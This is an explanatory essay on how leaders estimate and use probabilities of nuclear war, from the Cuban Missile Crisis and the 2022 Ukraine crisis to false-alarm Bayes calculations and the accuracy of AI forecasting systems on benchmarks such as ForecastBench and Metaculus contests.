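Sorensen recalled at Harvard that most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade Cuba. They did not know that the Soviets had nine tactical nuclear missiles there to use against an invasion force. The Harvard Gazette adds that Soviet field commanders had authority to fire them without further orders from Moscow. American participants learned this only at reunions with their former opponents after the Cold War, though they had discovered some of the weapons sooner. Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* reports that on 17 November 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, warned Kennedy that at least four kinds of Soviet short-range missile were still in Cuba.

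The tactical missiles made an invasion much more dangerous than the advisers thought. As a hypothetical example, suppose an official saw a 30 percent chance of an invasion and a 5 percent chance that an invasion would lead to nuclear use. The risk of nuclear use through an invasion would then be 1.5 percent. If he had known about the missiles and raised the second figure to 50 percent, that risk would have been 15 percent, even with no change in his view of Kennedy or Khrushchev.

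A nuclear war could also have started without an invasion. On 27 October American depth charges forced a Soviet submarine to the surface, and the Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In a passage reproduced in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Ellsberg writes that one man on board prevented its use by overruling two others. Cuban gunners were also firing at American planes for the first time that day, and their aim was improving every hour. Ellsberg therefore put the risk above the "one in ten" given by Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense. The Council on Foreign Relations' *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* (2026), an account of the same day, credits luck and personal courage as well as diplomacy with preventing war.

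Bundy published his figure before the tactical weapons were revealed at the reunions, so he could not have allowed for them. But some of the later evidence points to less danger. Khrushchev gave way on 28 October without waiting for an official American answer to his latest proposal, which suggests that he was more anxious to avoid war than Kennedy could have known.

### Fifty percent, if Russian lines collapsed

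In September 2022 Ukrainian troops routed the Russian army near Kharkiv, in the northeast, and were pushing toward Kherson, in the south. On 21 September President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff."

On 6 October Biden told donors in New York that there was a direct threat of nuclear use "if in fact things continue down the path they've been going". He also doubted that anyone could easily use a tactical nuclear weapon "and not end up with Armageddon". White House officials came to call this the "Armageddon speech", but both statements were conditional warnings, not predictions, and Biden gave no odds for either.

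Biden was reacting to intercepted Russian conversations. Sanger (2024), in *Biden's Armageddon Moment*, reported that one of Russia's most senior commanders had discussed the logistics of detonating a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. The CIA soon warned that the likelihood of nuclear use might rise to 50 percent or higher if Ukrainian forces destroyed the Russian defensive lines and looked as if they might try to retake Crimea.

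The 50 percent estimate was therefore conditional. Other detailed accounts confirm this but disagree about the condition. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, gives "up to" 50 percent if Russian lines failed dramatically and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt. W. J. Hennigan, in a New York Times article reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, mentions only a breach of Crimea's defenses. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, the condition in Bob Woodward's book *War* is that Ukrainian forces surround 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson. That October, an encirclement at Kherson was much closer to happening than an attack on Crimea. The agencies may have considered both, since an assessment described in a CNN report carried by ABC17 News covered several scenarios.

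People often left out the condition when they repeated the figure. In an interview published as MPR News' *Bob Woodward takes NPR behind the headline-grabbing moments in his new book* (2024), Woodward said, "It's 50%", and quoted an aide who called it a coin flip. Bergen (2024), writing for CNN, and Stein (2024), in *How impossible is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?*, also omitted the condition. So did the Belfer Center's notice of Kühn's article *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (2026).

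Suppose that a Russian collapse was 10 percent likely, that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in 50 percent of collapses, and that it would do so 2 percent of the time otherwise. The overall chance is

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068

or about 7 percent. Someone who heard only "50 percent" would overestimate the danger sevenfold. If a collapse was 30 percent likely, the overall chance would be about 16 percent.

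Woodward also describes the estimate as rising from 5 percent to 10 and then to 50. The first two figures seem to be for nuclear use in general and the third for nuclear use after a collapse. If so, the overall risk rose much less than tenfold. Officials told CNN in the early autumn that the likelihood was perhaps the highest since the invasion but "still not probable", according to KSL's *US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon*. That is more consistent with 7 or 16 percent than with 50 percent.

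### What public forecasters said

Several groups and individuals published their own odds that autumn, including Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters; Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project; and the physicist Max Tegmark. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected their estimates.

| Forecaster | Date in 2022 | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
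| Samotsvety | 4 October | Russia detonates a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 12 months | 16% |
| Samotsvety | 4 October | Nuclear war spreads beyond Ukraine | 12 months | 1.6% |
| Tegmark | 7 October | Global nuclear war | "Imminent" | 17% |
| Swift Centre | 13 October | Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | 6 months | 9% |
| Hypermind prediction market | 27 October | Hostile nuclear detonation | 2 months | 11% |
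| Good Judgment | 18 November | Russia detonates a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 12 months | 5% |

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Hypermind's 11 percent looks lower than Samotsvety's 16, but a risk of 11 percent every two months would add up to about 50 percent in a year. Hypermind's traders were probably not predicting that, since they could expect the danger to pass with the fighting at Kherson. The danger did pass, and *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (National Security Desk, 2026) recounts Russia's announcement on 9 November that it would withdraw from the city. Good Judgment's estimate of 5 percent came nine days later, so the news may explain much of the gap between that estimate and Samotsvety's.

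The forecasters disagreed more about what would follow a first detonation. Assuming any wider nuclear war would have begun in Ukraine, Samotsvety's two figures imply a 10 percent chance (1.6 ÷ 16) that the use of one weapon there would lead to such a war. Biden thought escalation would be very hard to avoid. Tegmark gave global nuclear war a higher probability than Samotsvety gave to the use of a single weapon.

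Samotsvety and the CIA may hardly have disagreed. Someone who accepted the CIA's 50 percent chance of nuclear use in a collapse, and assumed a 30 percent chance of collapse and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use otherwise, would reach Samotsvety's overall figure of 16 percent. Some specialists were less worried. In *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, Podvig (2022) wrote in mid-October that a strike was not a threat, "at least not yet".

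### Why the figures are so hard to check

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no useful base rate for nuclear escalation. Stein concludes that nobody can estimate its likelihood, for much the same reason that von Mises refused to give odds for a battle. Yet in the same article she judges that escalation through miscalculation was "not a grave concern" in the weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration, which implies that she thought the probability was low.

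Decades without nuclear use are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If ten crises had each carried a 5 percent risk, the world would have had a 60 percent chance of getting through all of them. Even at 20 percent each, the chance would have been about 11 percent.

We can learn even less from a single peaceful outcome. Kennedy's highest figure implied a 50 percent chance that the missile crisis would end without war, and Bundy's implied a 99 percent chance that it would end without a nuclear exchange. The result was therefore only about twice as likely under Bundy's figure as under Kennedy's, and even that comparison is imperfect because the two men were estimating different events. The 2022 result fits a 5 percent forecast only slightly better than a 16 percent one. Nobody can score the CIA's 50 percent estimate, because the Russians withdrew from Kherson before the Ukrainians could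 surround them.

Near misses offer some evidence where there is no base rate, but they are open to interpretation. The submarine incident shows how close a nuclear launch came, but also that a man on board stopped it. Analysts can instead list the ways a nuclear war might begin and estimate the probability of each, though usually with little evidence. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, uses 14 scenarios that differ in, for example, whether escalation is intentional and whether a conventional war comes first. Such a list makes it harder to overlook an accidental route to war, like the one the submarine incident could have started.

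The CIA's estimate may also have reduced the danger it described, because the Biden administration responded by warning Moscow and asking other countries to do the same.

### Threats meant to raise the estimate

An adversary may want a leader to think nuclear war is likely. Putin had this motive in 2022, because frightened governments might send Ukraine fewer weapons. In late October, after a harsh international reaction, he claimed that Russia had only hinted at nuclear use in reply to Western statements. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and December 2024. Perkovich thinks only one, in September and early October 2022, deserved to be taken seriously.

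Perkovich judges a statement by asking whether the speaker can order a launch, whether the statement makes a clear demand, whether the state's losses meet its own stated conditions for nuclear use, and whether the state has to act at once. He judges physical moves by asking whether they are secret, hard to detect and rare, whether they involve nuclear weapons, and whether they suit an attack better than they suit protecting the country's own forces.

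Secret preparations are better evidence than public threats that a leader is serious, because a bluffer wants people to notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of bluffing leaders and 90 percent of serious ones would give a speech threatening nuclear use. Hearing the speech should raise the estimated probability that the leader is serious from 5 percent to less than 6. If only 2 percent of bluffers but 60 percent of serious leaders would secretly load warheads onto missiles, discovering that a leader had done so should raise the estimate from 5 percent to about 61.

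Even secret moves can be signals, however. In March 2022 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, sent two extra nuclear-armed submarines to sea unannounced, intending the Russians to detect them. The evidence about Russia's nuclear weapons that autumn was also disputed. Biden's briefers told him there was no sign of weapons moving, while Stein mentions unconfirmed reports that Russia had taken some out of storage. According to CNN, American officials disagreed about the quality of the intelligence and how to interpret it.

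### How small risks add up

A leader may reasonably accept a 5 percent risk of nuclear war in one crisis, but the total risk becomes large if leaders keep accepting it. Each such crisis has a 95 percent chance of ending without nuclear war, so the chance that ten in a row do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten ends in nuclear war. Adding the ten risks together would give 50 percent, which is too high because it counts cases in which several crises end in war more than once.

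The same arithmetic applies to risks that recur each year. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, calculates that an annual risk of one in ten thousand comes to about 1 percent over a century. An annual risk of one in a thousand would come to about 10 percent. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that even a very low annual risk makes nuclear war nearly certain over enough years, if the risk does not fall.

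The risk may fall, though. Bundy believed that the chances of nuclear war had shrunk with every decade since the Second World War, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*. If the first crisis carried a 5 percent risk and leaders learned enough from each crisis to halve the risk in the next, the total risk over ten crises would be about 10 percent, compared with about 40 percent if the risk stayed at 5 percent each time. But a run of successes can teach leaders that threats are empty. Stein worries that Putin's reputation for bluffing will encourage NATO to keep calling his bluff, and that he may one day mean it.

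### Alarm or estimate?

The published odds for 1962 were all estimated after the crisis, so they cannot have guided Kennedy's decisions, though his own view of the danger probably did. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the risk of nuclear war was low and complained that the United States had let the Soviets off too easily. Kennedy feared losing control of events. He chose a blockade over bombing, and on 27 October he secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey.

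In 2022 the CIA's warning "got everyone's attention fast", an official told Sanger. Biden ordered his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to contact the Russians, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin warned his Russian counterpart directly on 21 October. American officials also briefed Germany's chancellor so that he could urge China's leader to speak out against nuclear use. In November William Burns, the CIA's director, told the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service what would follow a nuclear attack. Woodward's *Excerpts From 'War'* describes a team that Sullivan had already set up in May to plan for unlikely disasters, including nuclear use.

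It is less clear whether the estimate reduced military aid to Ukraine. Desyatnikov argues in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (2026) that Russia's threats constrained Biden's support. Stein thinks the threats failed "again and again", because the allies kept sending more advanced weapons. Both could be right if the threats delayed some weapons without stopping them. Neither separates the effect of the 50 percent estimate from the effect of Putin's speeches.

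These figures may have served more as warnings than as estimates. Sanger writes that nobody knew how to assess the accuracy of the CIA's figure, but that no president could have dismissed it. According to Woodward's *All the Presidents Men* (2025), Sullivan often found "false precision" in intelligence numbers but felt unable to dismiss this one.

Knowing that the risk is elevated is enough to justify a precaution with little downside. Suppose that nuclear use would be a loss of 1,000, and that warning Moscow would be a loss of 1 and cut the risk by a tenth. The warning is worth giving whenever the risk is above 1 percent, so it is justified whether the true figure is 7 or 50 percent. Now suppose that withholding long-range missiles from Ukraine would also cut the risk by a tenth but would be a loss of 20. Withholding them makes sense only if the risk is above 20 percent, so a president who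 mistook the conditional 50 percent for the overall chance would withhold the missiles when he should send them.

The conditional figure is the right one for some decisions. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Sanger that the better the Ukrainians did at driving the Russians out, the more likely Putin was to threaten or use a nuclear weapon. A president deciding whether to help Ukraine break through toward Crimea should start from the 50 percent, because that help would help bring about the collapse that figure assumes.

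## Using probabilities under stress and time pressure

President Obama had months to question the estimates about Abbottabad, but a leader who learns that missiles may be on their way has only minutes. Stress and time pressure make it harder to keep several figures in mind, but researchers disagree about whether these conditions make people bolder or more cautious.

### What stress and deadlines do in the laboratory

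Psychologists often create acute stress by making volunteers hold a hand in ice water or speak to a panel of judges. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), which pooled the results of many studies, found that stress impaired working memory, which people use to hold and combine information, and made them worse at switching between ways of looking at a problem. A stressed leader may therefore struggle to multiply the probabilities of two steps, or to remember that an estimate applied only if Russian lines collapsed.

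The effect on risk-taking is less clear. Researchers who pooled 68 samples, with 9,544 participants, found that frightened or anxious people took fewer risks and judged risks to be higher. The average correlation was 0.22, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation, and results differed widely between studies. Researchers who pooled studies of stress, rather than fear, concluded that stressed people take more risks. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) tested 120 people on two days and found no effect.

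Experiments with deadlines also have conflicting results. People tend to play safe when a choice is described in terms of gains, and to gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, a deadline strengthened both tendencies, and eye-tracking showed that hurried participants looked at less of the information. But *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, reports that most studies found people more willing to gamble for gains under time pressure. An adviser who cannot predict how haste will affect a leader's choice can at least describe the outcome both ways, as the number of missiles destroyed and the number left.

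Most of these volunteers were young, and they were usually playing for small sums. Heads of government are older, have advisers and may have been through crises before, but they may also go days without proper sleep. The laboratory results are a good reason to keep a briefing simple, but an adviser can't use them to work out how far to correct a president's judgment.

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation, is a closer imitation. The player is a president with about 15 minutes to respond to an incoming nuclear attack. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tried it on students and Washington policy professionals in 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. A seminar notice from the program reports their conclusion that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in that position. The players knew that nobody would die, however, so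 the simulation could not fully reproduce the stress of a real attack.

### Six days in October 1962

When Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, the Joint Chiefs favored an attack whether or not the missiles were ready to fire. They would rather have done nothing than bomb only the medium-range missiles, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Most of Kennedy's civilian advisers also leaned toward bombing at first. One of them recalled in Time that Kennedy told them to keep meeting until they agreed on a course.

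By 20 October Defense Secretary McNamara was arguing for a blockade. He said a sudden attack might provoke a Soviet response that escalated to general war, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade, and asked how many an air strike could destroy.

He got an answer the next morning, but the surviving records differ on what it was. In *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, McCone (1962) wrote that McNamara and General Taylor could not guarantee the destruction of all the missiles and "indicated a 90 per cent probability". In Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Taylor says, "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles." According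 to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Taylor asked at a meeting of the Chiefs that afternoon about the chances of "getting the known targets", and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, replied "90 percent".

McCone's version implied only a 10 percent chance that any missile would survive, which was very different from destroying 90 percent of the known missiles. The Americans assumed that there were about 48 missiles on the island and had located only about 30, so destroying 90 percent of those would eliminate 27 and leave 21. If each of the 30 had an independent 90 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 30 was 0.9^30, or about 4 percent.

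McCone probably misunderstood. General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, told the same meeting that even under the best conditions it was unlikely to destroy every known missile. McCone had arrived 15 or 20 minutes late and may have missed the explanation.

Advisers also raised arguments against bombing besides the figure. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, said that it would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and could lead to general nuclear war. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, saw "no sure way of limiting conflict" after a strike, according to the National Security Archive. Taylor still wanted to bomb the next morning, without warning. That afternoon he told the other Chiefs that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected the White House and that there would be no air strike for now.

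The extra days gave Kennedy time to ask what a strike would leave behind and gave its opponents time to develop an alternative, though they did not produce agreement. If he had had to decide on the first day, he might well have ordered the bombing. But he could wait only because the Soviets did not yet know he had found the missiles, and while he waited, their crews were getting more of them ready.

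### Warnings that left only minutes

A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and one launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner. On 3 October 1979 an American radar gave a false warning of a launch off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call and later said the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

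On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, showed a mass Soviet attack because a test scenario had entered the live system. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that the satellites and radars were detecting no missiles. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes, according to the defense secretary's report in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. That account may oversimplify events, because the National Security Archive has since reported that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway".

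Sources disagree about when Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a 3 a.m. call about a Soviet attack. He was about to telephone Carter when Odom told him the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. June fits the time of night better. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the November alarm came shortly before 9 a.m., whereas a faulty chip set off the June one at 2:26 a.m.

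On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass warnings up the chain of command. RFE/RL notes that tension was high because a Soviet plane had recently shot down an airliner, killing 269 people. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov decided the alarm was false because he thought the Americans would not start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing.

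### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

The answer depends on the sensor and on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the *prior*. Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance of a real attack = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. If the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000 per check, ten million checks would include about 100 attacks. The sensor would detect about 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1 percent, would be real.

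With a prior of 1 in 100, the same ten million checks would include 100,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 99,000 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about 91 percent of alarms would be real. The table adds a second, independent sensor with the same record, which has had time to detect any missiles and shows none.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After the second sensor shows nothing |
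|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

The sensor is equally reliable in every row. Someone who hears that it is "99 percent reliable" may conclude that any alarm is 99 percent likely to be real, when the true probability could be 1 percent.

The prior has to be the chance of an attack at this check. A 5 percent chance of attack within a year, spread evenly, is about 1 in 7,300 on any one day. If the sensor makes one check a day, an alarm then means a 12 percent chance of a real attack. Using the annual 5 percent as the prior would wrongly give 98 percent.

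A crisis raises the prior probability of an attack. When a false alarm occurred in November 1979, tension was fairly low and officials were skeptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same alarm at a tense moment might have made them more nervous. Some extra worry would have been justified, but fear could also have pushed their prior higher than the evidence supported. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because both sides move forces and test equipment. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 100, the probability that an alarm signaled a real attack would fall from the 91 percent in the table to 50 percent.

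Petrov's first reason shows how the details of an alarm can outweigh a high prior probability of attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that only five missiles would appear in 1 percent of real attacks but in half of all false alarms. Seeing five would then reduce a 91 percent chance of attack to about 17 percent.

### Preparing before the crisis

Leaders can use the break-even calculation to agree on *thresholds* for action beforehand. Suppose that starting bomber engines loses 1 if the alarm is false and gains 1,000 if it is real. The break-even probability is about 0.1 percent, so even a 1 percent chance of attack justifies starting them. Launching missiles might lose 1,000 if the alarm is false and, if it is real, gain only 10 over retaliating later with the surviving submarines. The break-even probability would then be about 99 percent, so even a 91 percent chance of attack would be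 too low to justify launching.

The American warning system already had thresholds of a kind. Duty officers first held a conference on a possible threat, then brought in senior commanders if it looked serious, and brought in the president only after that. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 conferences on possible threats in 18 months. Four went to the second stage and none to the third. The Air Force's bomber command had been alerting crews at any sign of attack. After the June 1980 alarms, the Air Force required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first. This record shows that thresholds can filter out false alarms in peacetime, but not how they would perform in a real attack.

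Staff should also rehearse the format of the briefing. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists were essential under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario. The evidence is better on which options a briefing should list. In a survey experiment by Weiner, more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was an explicit option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*.

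Adding a worse option can make a harmful one more acceptable. Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, asked 2,957 Americans to choose between continuing an imaginary ground war with Iran and ending it with a nuclear strike. When participants saw a strike that would kill 2 million civilians beside one that would kill 100,000, support for the smaller strike rose, although the comparison turned 59 people against bombing altogether. The participants were members of the public answering an online survey. A president with advisers in the room might resist the comparison better, or might be too rushed to notice its effect.

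The briefer should give one figure and the condition it depends on. In 1962, a briefer might have said, "If we strike tomorrow, we expect to destroy about 27 of the 48 missiles we think are in Cuba, and to leave about 21." That would have been hard to mistake for a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. The research on working memory also supports giving fewer figures, although the studies did not test briefings.

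Finally, *one named person should state the base rate*. In July 1980 that person could have said that none of the last 147 possible threats had been an attack. The evidence for this recommendation is indirect. Training that included base rates improved forecasters' accuracy, but those forecasters were not working in an emergency. The same person should also say what is different this time, because a long run of false alarms can make people complacent. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause "a real alarm to be ignored", according to a memo posted by the National Security Archive.

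### Would faster AI analysis give leaders more time?

If Soviet missiles were 30 minutes away, an AI system that compared data from every sensor within seconds could leave a president more of that time to decide. In November 1979, officers saw the first anomalies within a minute but took up to five more minutes to reach an official judgment. Saving those minutes would matter little with 30 minutes of warning, but a great deal if a submarine's missile was five minutes away.

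Earlier improvements in warning made faster launches practical, so not all of the extra time went to deliberation. Radars in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and satellites later extended this to between 25 and 30, according to the National Security Archive. In the late 1970s, American war plans came to include an option to launch while an attack was still under way. Bruce Blair, a nuclear weapons expert, thinks this weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack before responding. AI analysis could also lead to faster launches if commanders expect an order as soon as the estimate appears, or if each side fears that the other's AI will let it strike first.

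In a slower crisis, the risk is that a quick answer ends the discussion early. On 16 October 1962, an AI system might have worked out how many missiles a strike would miss, but it could equally have produced a finished strike plan before McNamara had made the case for a blockade.

Faster analysis gives a leader more time only if the deadline stays the same. Governments could therefore set the deadline at the last moment when a decision would still be useful, and reserve the minutes saved for checking a second sensor and hearing the case against acting.

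## Getting a probability from an AI system

Before relying on a percentage from an AI system, a war cabinet needs to know how the system arrived at it and how accurate its past figures have been. The systems best suited to estimating probabilities are *AI forecasters*, language models that output probabilities for future events, usually using search tools and a fixed research procedure. The best of them now roughly match top human forecasters on short-term questions about public events, but there is far less evidence of how well they do on the questions that matter most in a war.

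### From a question to a percentage

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes each step of an AI forecaster that answers yes-or-no questions. The user has to supply a definite outcome and a date, which the Joint Chiefs failed to do in 1961. The program sorts the question by type and gives the model suitable tools, such as a database of past prices for a question about a share price. It also gives the model a starting point, which is the market price if people are already betting on the question in a prediction market, or a base rate if the question is about published statistics.

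The model then researches the question in up to ten steps. At each step it can search the web, open a page, fetch data or submit an answer. It also updates a short written record of its current probability, its confidence level, the main evidence on each side and any open questions.

Murphy illustrates this with a 2025 question about whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July. The estimate in one run started at 50 percent and fell to 5 after the first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65 when the model found President Trump's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico and evidence that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there through several more searches. At the last step it dropped to 28 without any new evidence, because the model combined two earlier clues and concluded that the site used fixed map images, which might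 take years to update. The site did not make the change in time.

The program repeats the procedure five times because different searches turn up different evidence. The five runs on WorldAtlas averaged 57 percent, so the other four must have averaged about 64. The five-run average was worse than the best single run, but over hundreds of questions, averaging several runs did better than relying on one. Averaging the log-odds, as in the second calculation for the bin Laden estimates, did slightly better than a plain average.

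The last step corrects the figure for overconfidence or underconfidence in past results, as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. The correction made no clear difference in Murphy's tests with the main model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program also keeps every submitted answer between 2 and 98 percent. A question takes one to eight minutes, and five runs cost about 60 cents.

Other systems are simpler. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs dozens of its own bots, each of which searches for news, answers the same prompt five times and combines the answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* prints the prompt, which asks for the time left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That is good advice for most questions, and two-thirds of the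 yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament turned out "no". A staff watching for a surprise attack should still find out whether its system has such an instruction, because an attack would break the status quo.

### Stated probabilities, token probabilities and spread

Suppose a staff asks an AI system whether a neighboring army will attack by 30 June. The staff could get three different numbers from the system, and a careless briefer might call any of them "the AI's confidence".

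The first kind of probability is the one the model writes in its answer, such as "70 percent". Murphy's system and Metaculus's bots both use these stated probabilities.

The second comes from inside the model. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If it has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an attack will happen, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.9. That is the chance that the model will write "yes", and it can be treated as the chance of an attack only if testing has shown that the two match. The wording also matters, because the model splits the probability of much the same answer among "yes", "probably" and "an attack is likely". Even so, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a review which found that models' stated confidence was less reliable than their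 token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence.

The third number is the spread across repeated runs. If five runs give 40, 55, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the answer depends heavily on which pages the model happened to find. But five runs that all give 70 percent do not show that the evidence is strong, because they come from one model reading much the same news. The design of the system also affects the spread. When Murphy added the written record to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread on prediction-market questions fell from about 9 percentage points to 3, and accuracy improved. Adding the record to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 neither narrowed the spread nor clearly improved accuracy.

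To judge analytic confidence, which none of these numbers measures, a staff should ask the system which findings are likely to emerge in the next month and how each would change the probability it gave.

### How accurate are they?

ForecastBench, the main public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, issues 500 new questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them, the "dataset" questions, from statistics such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms. One market question, reproduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by 30 September 2025.

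In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, announced that several AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. This means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would appear by chance about 41 percent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

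An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for summer 2026, the first to win one of these seasonal contests, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Earlier, on 20 August, a bot called "laertes" was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) works with an AI forecasting company and thinks AI systems are now nearly as good as the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* he likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

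A high place in the Cup can also mean less than it seems, because many entrants answer few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

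The newest result comes from FutureEval, a separate Metaculus contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that the professionals had won by an average of 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out luck (p = 0.935). On a question whose answer is yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. The last column of the table uses that formula to convert each season's average score into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened and that the professionals had called 70 percent likely.

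| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A staff that wants to pool several AI systems should therefore choose a few with good records.

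### An old human baseline and a copied price

Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objected to the ForecastBench announcement within weeks. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, so it was comparing the latest AI systems with a two-year-old human score, with a statistical adjustment because the questions differed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and revise often. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But the institute also lists the age of the baseline as a weakness, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

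FutureEval partly answers this objection. Its professionals forecast during the same season as the bots. In the spring contest, the bots came close to the professionals, even though the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while each question was open to the bots for only an hour and a half.

The second objection is that a system could score well on the market questions by copying other people's judgment. ForecastBench shows every participant, human or AI, a recent market price for each of these questions, which is in effect a forecast. Good Judgment pointed out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

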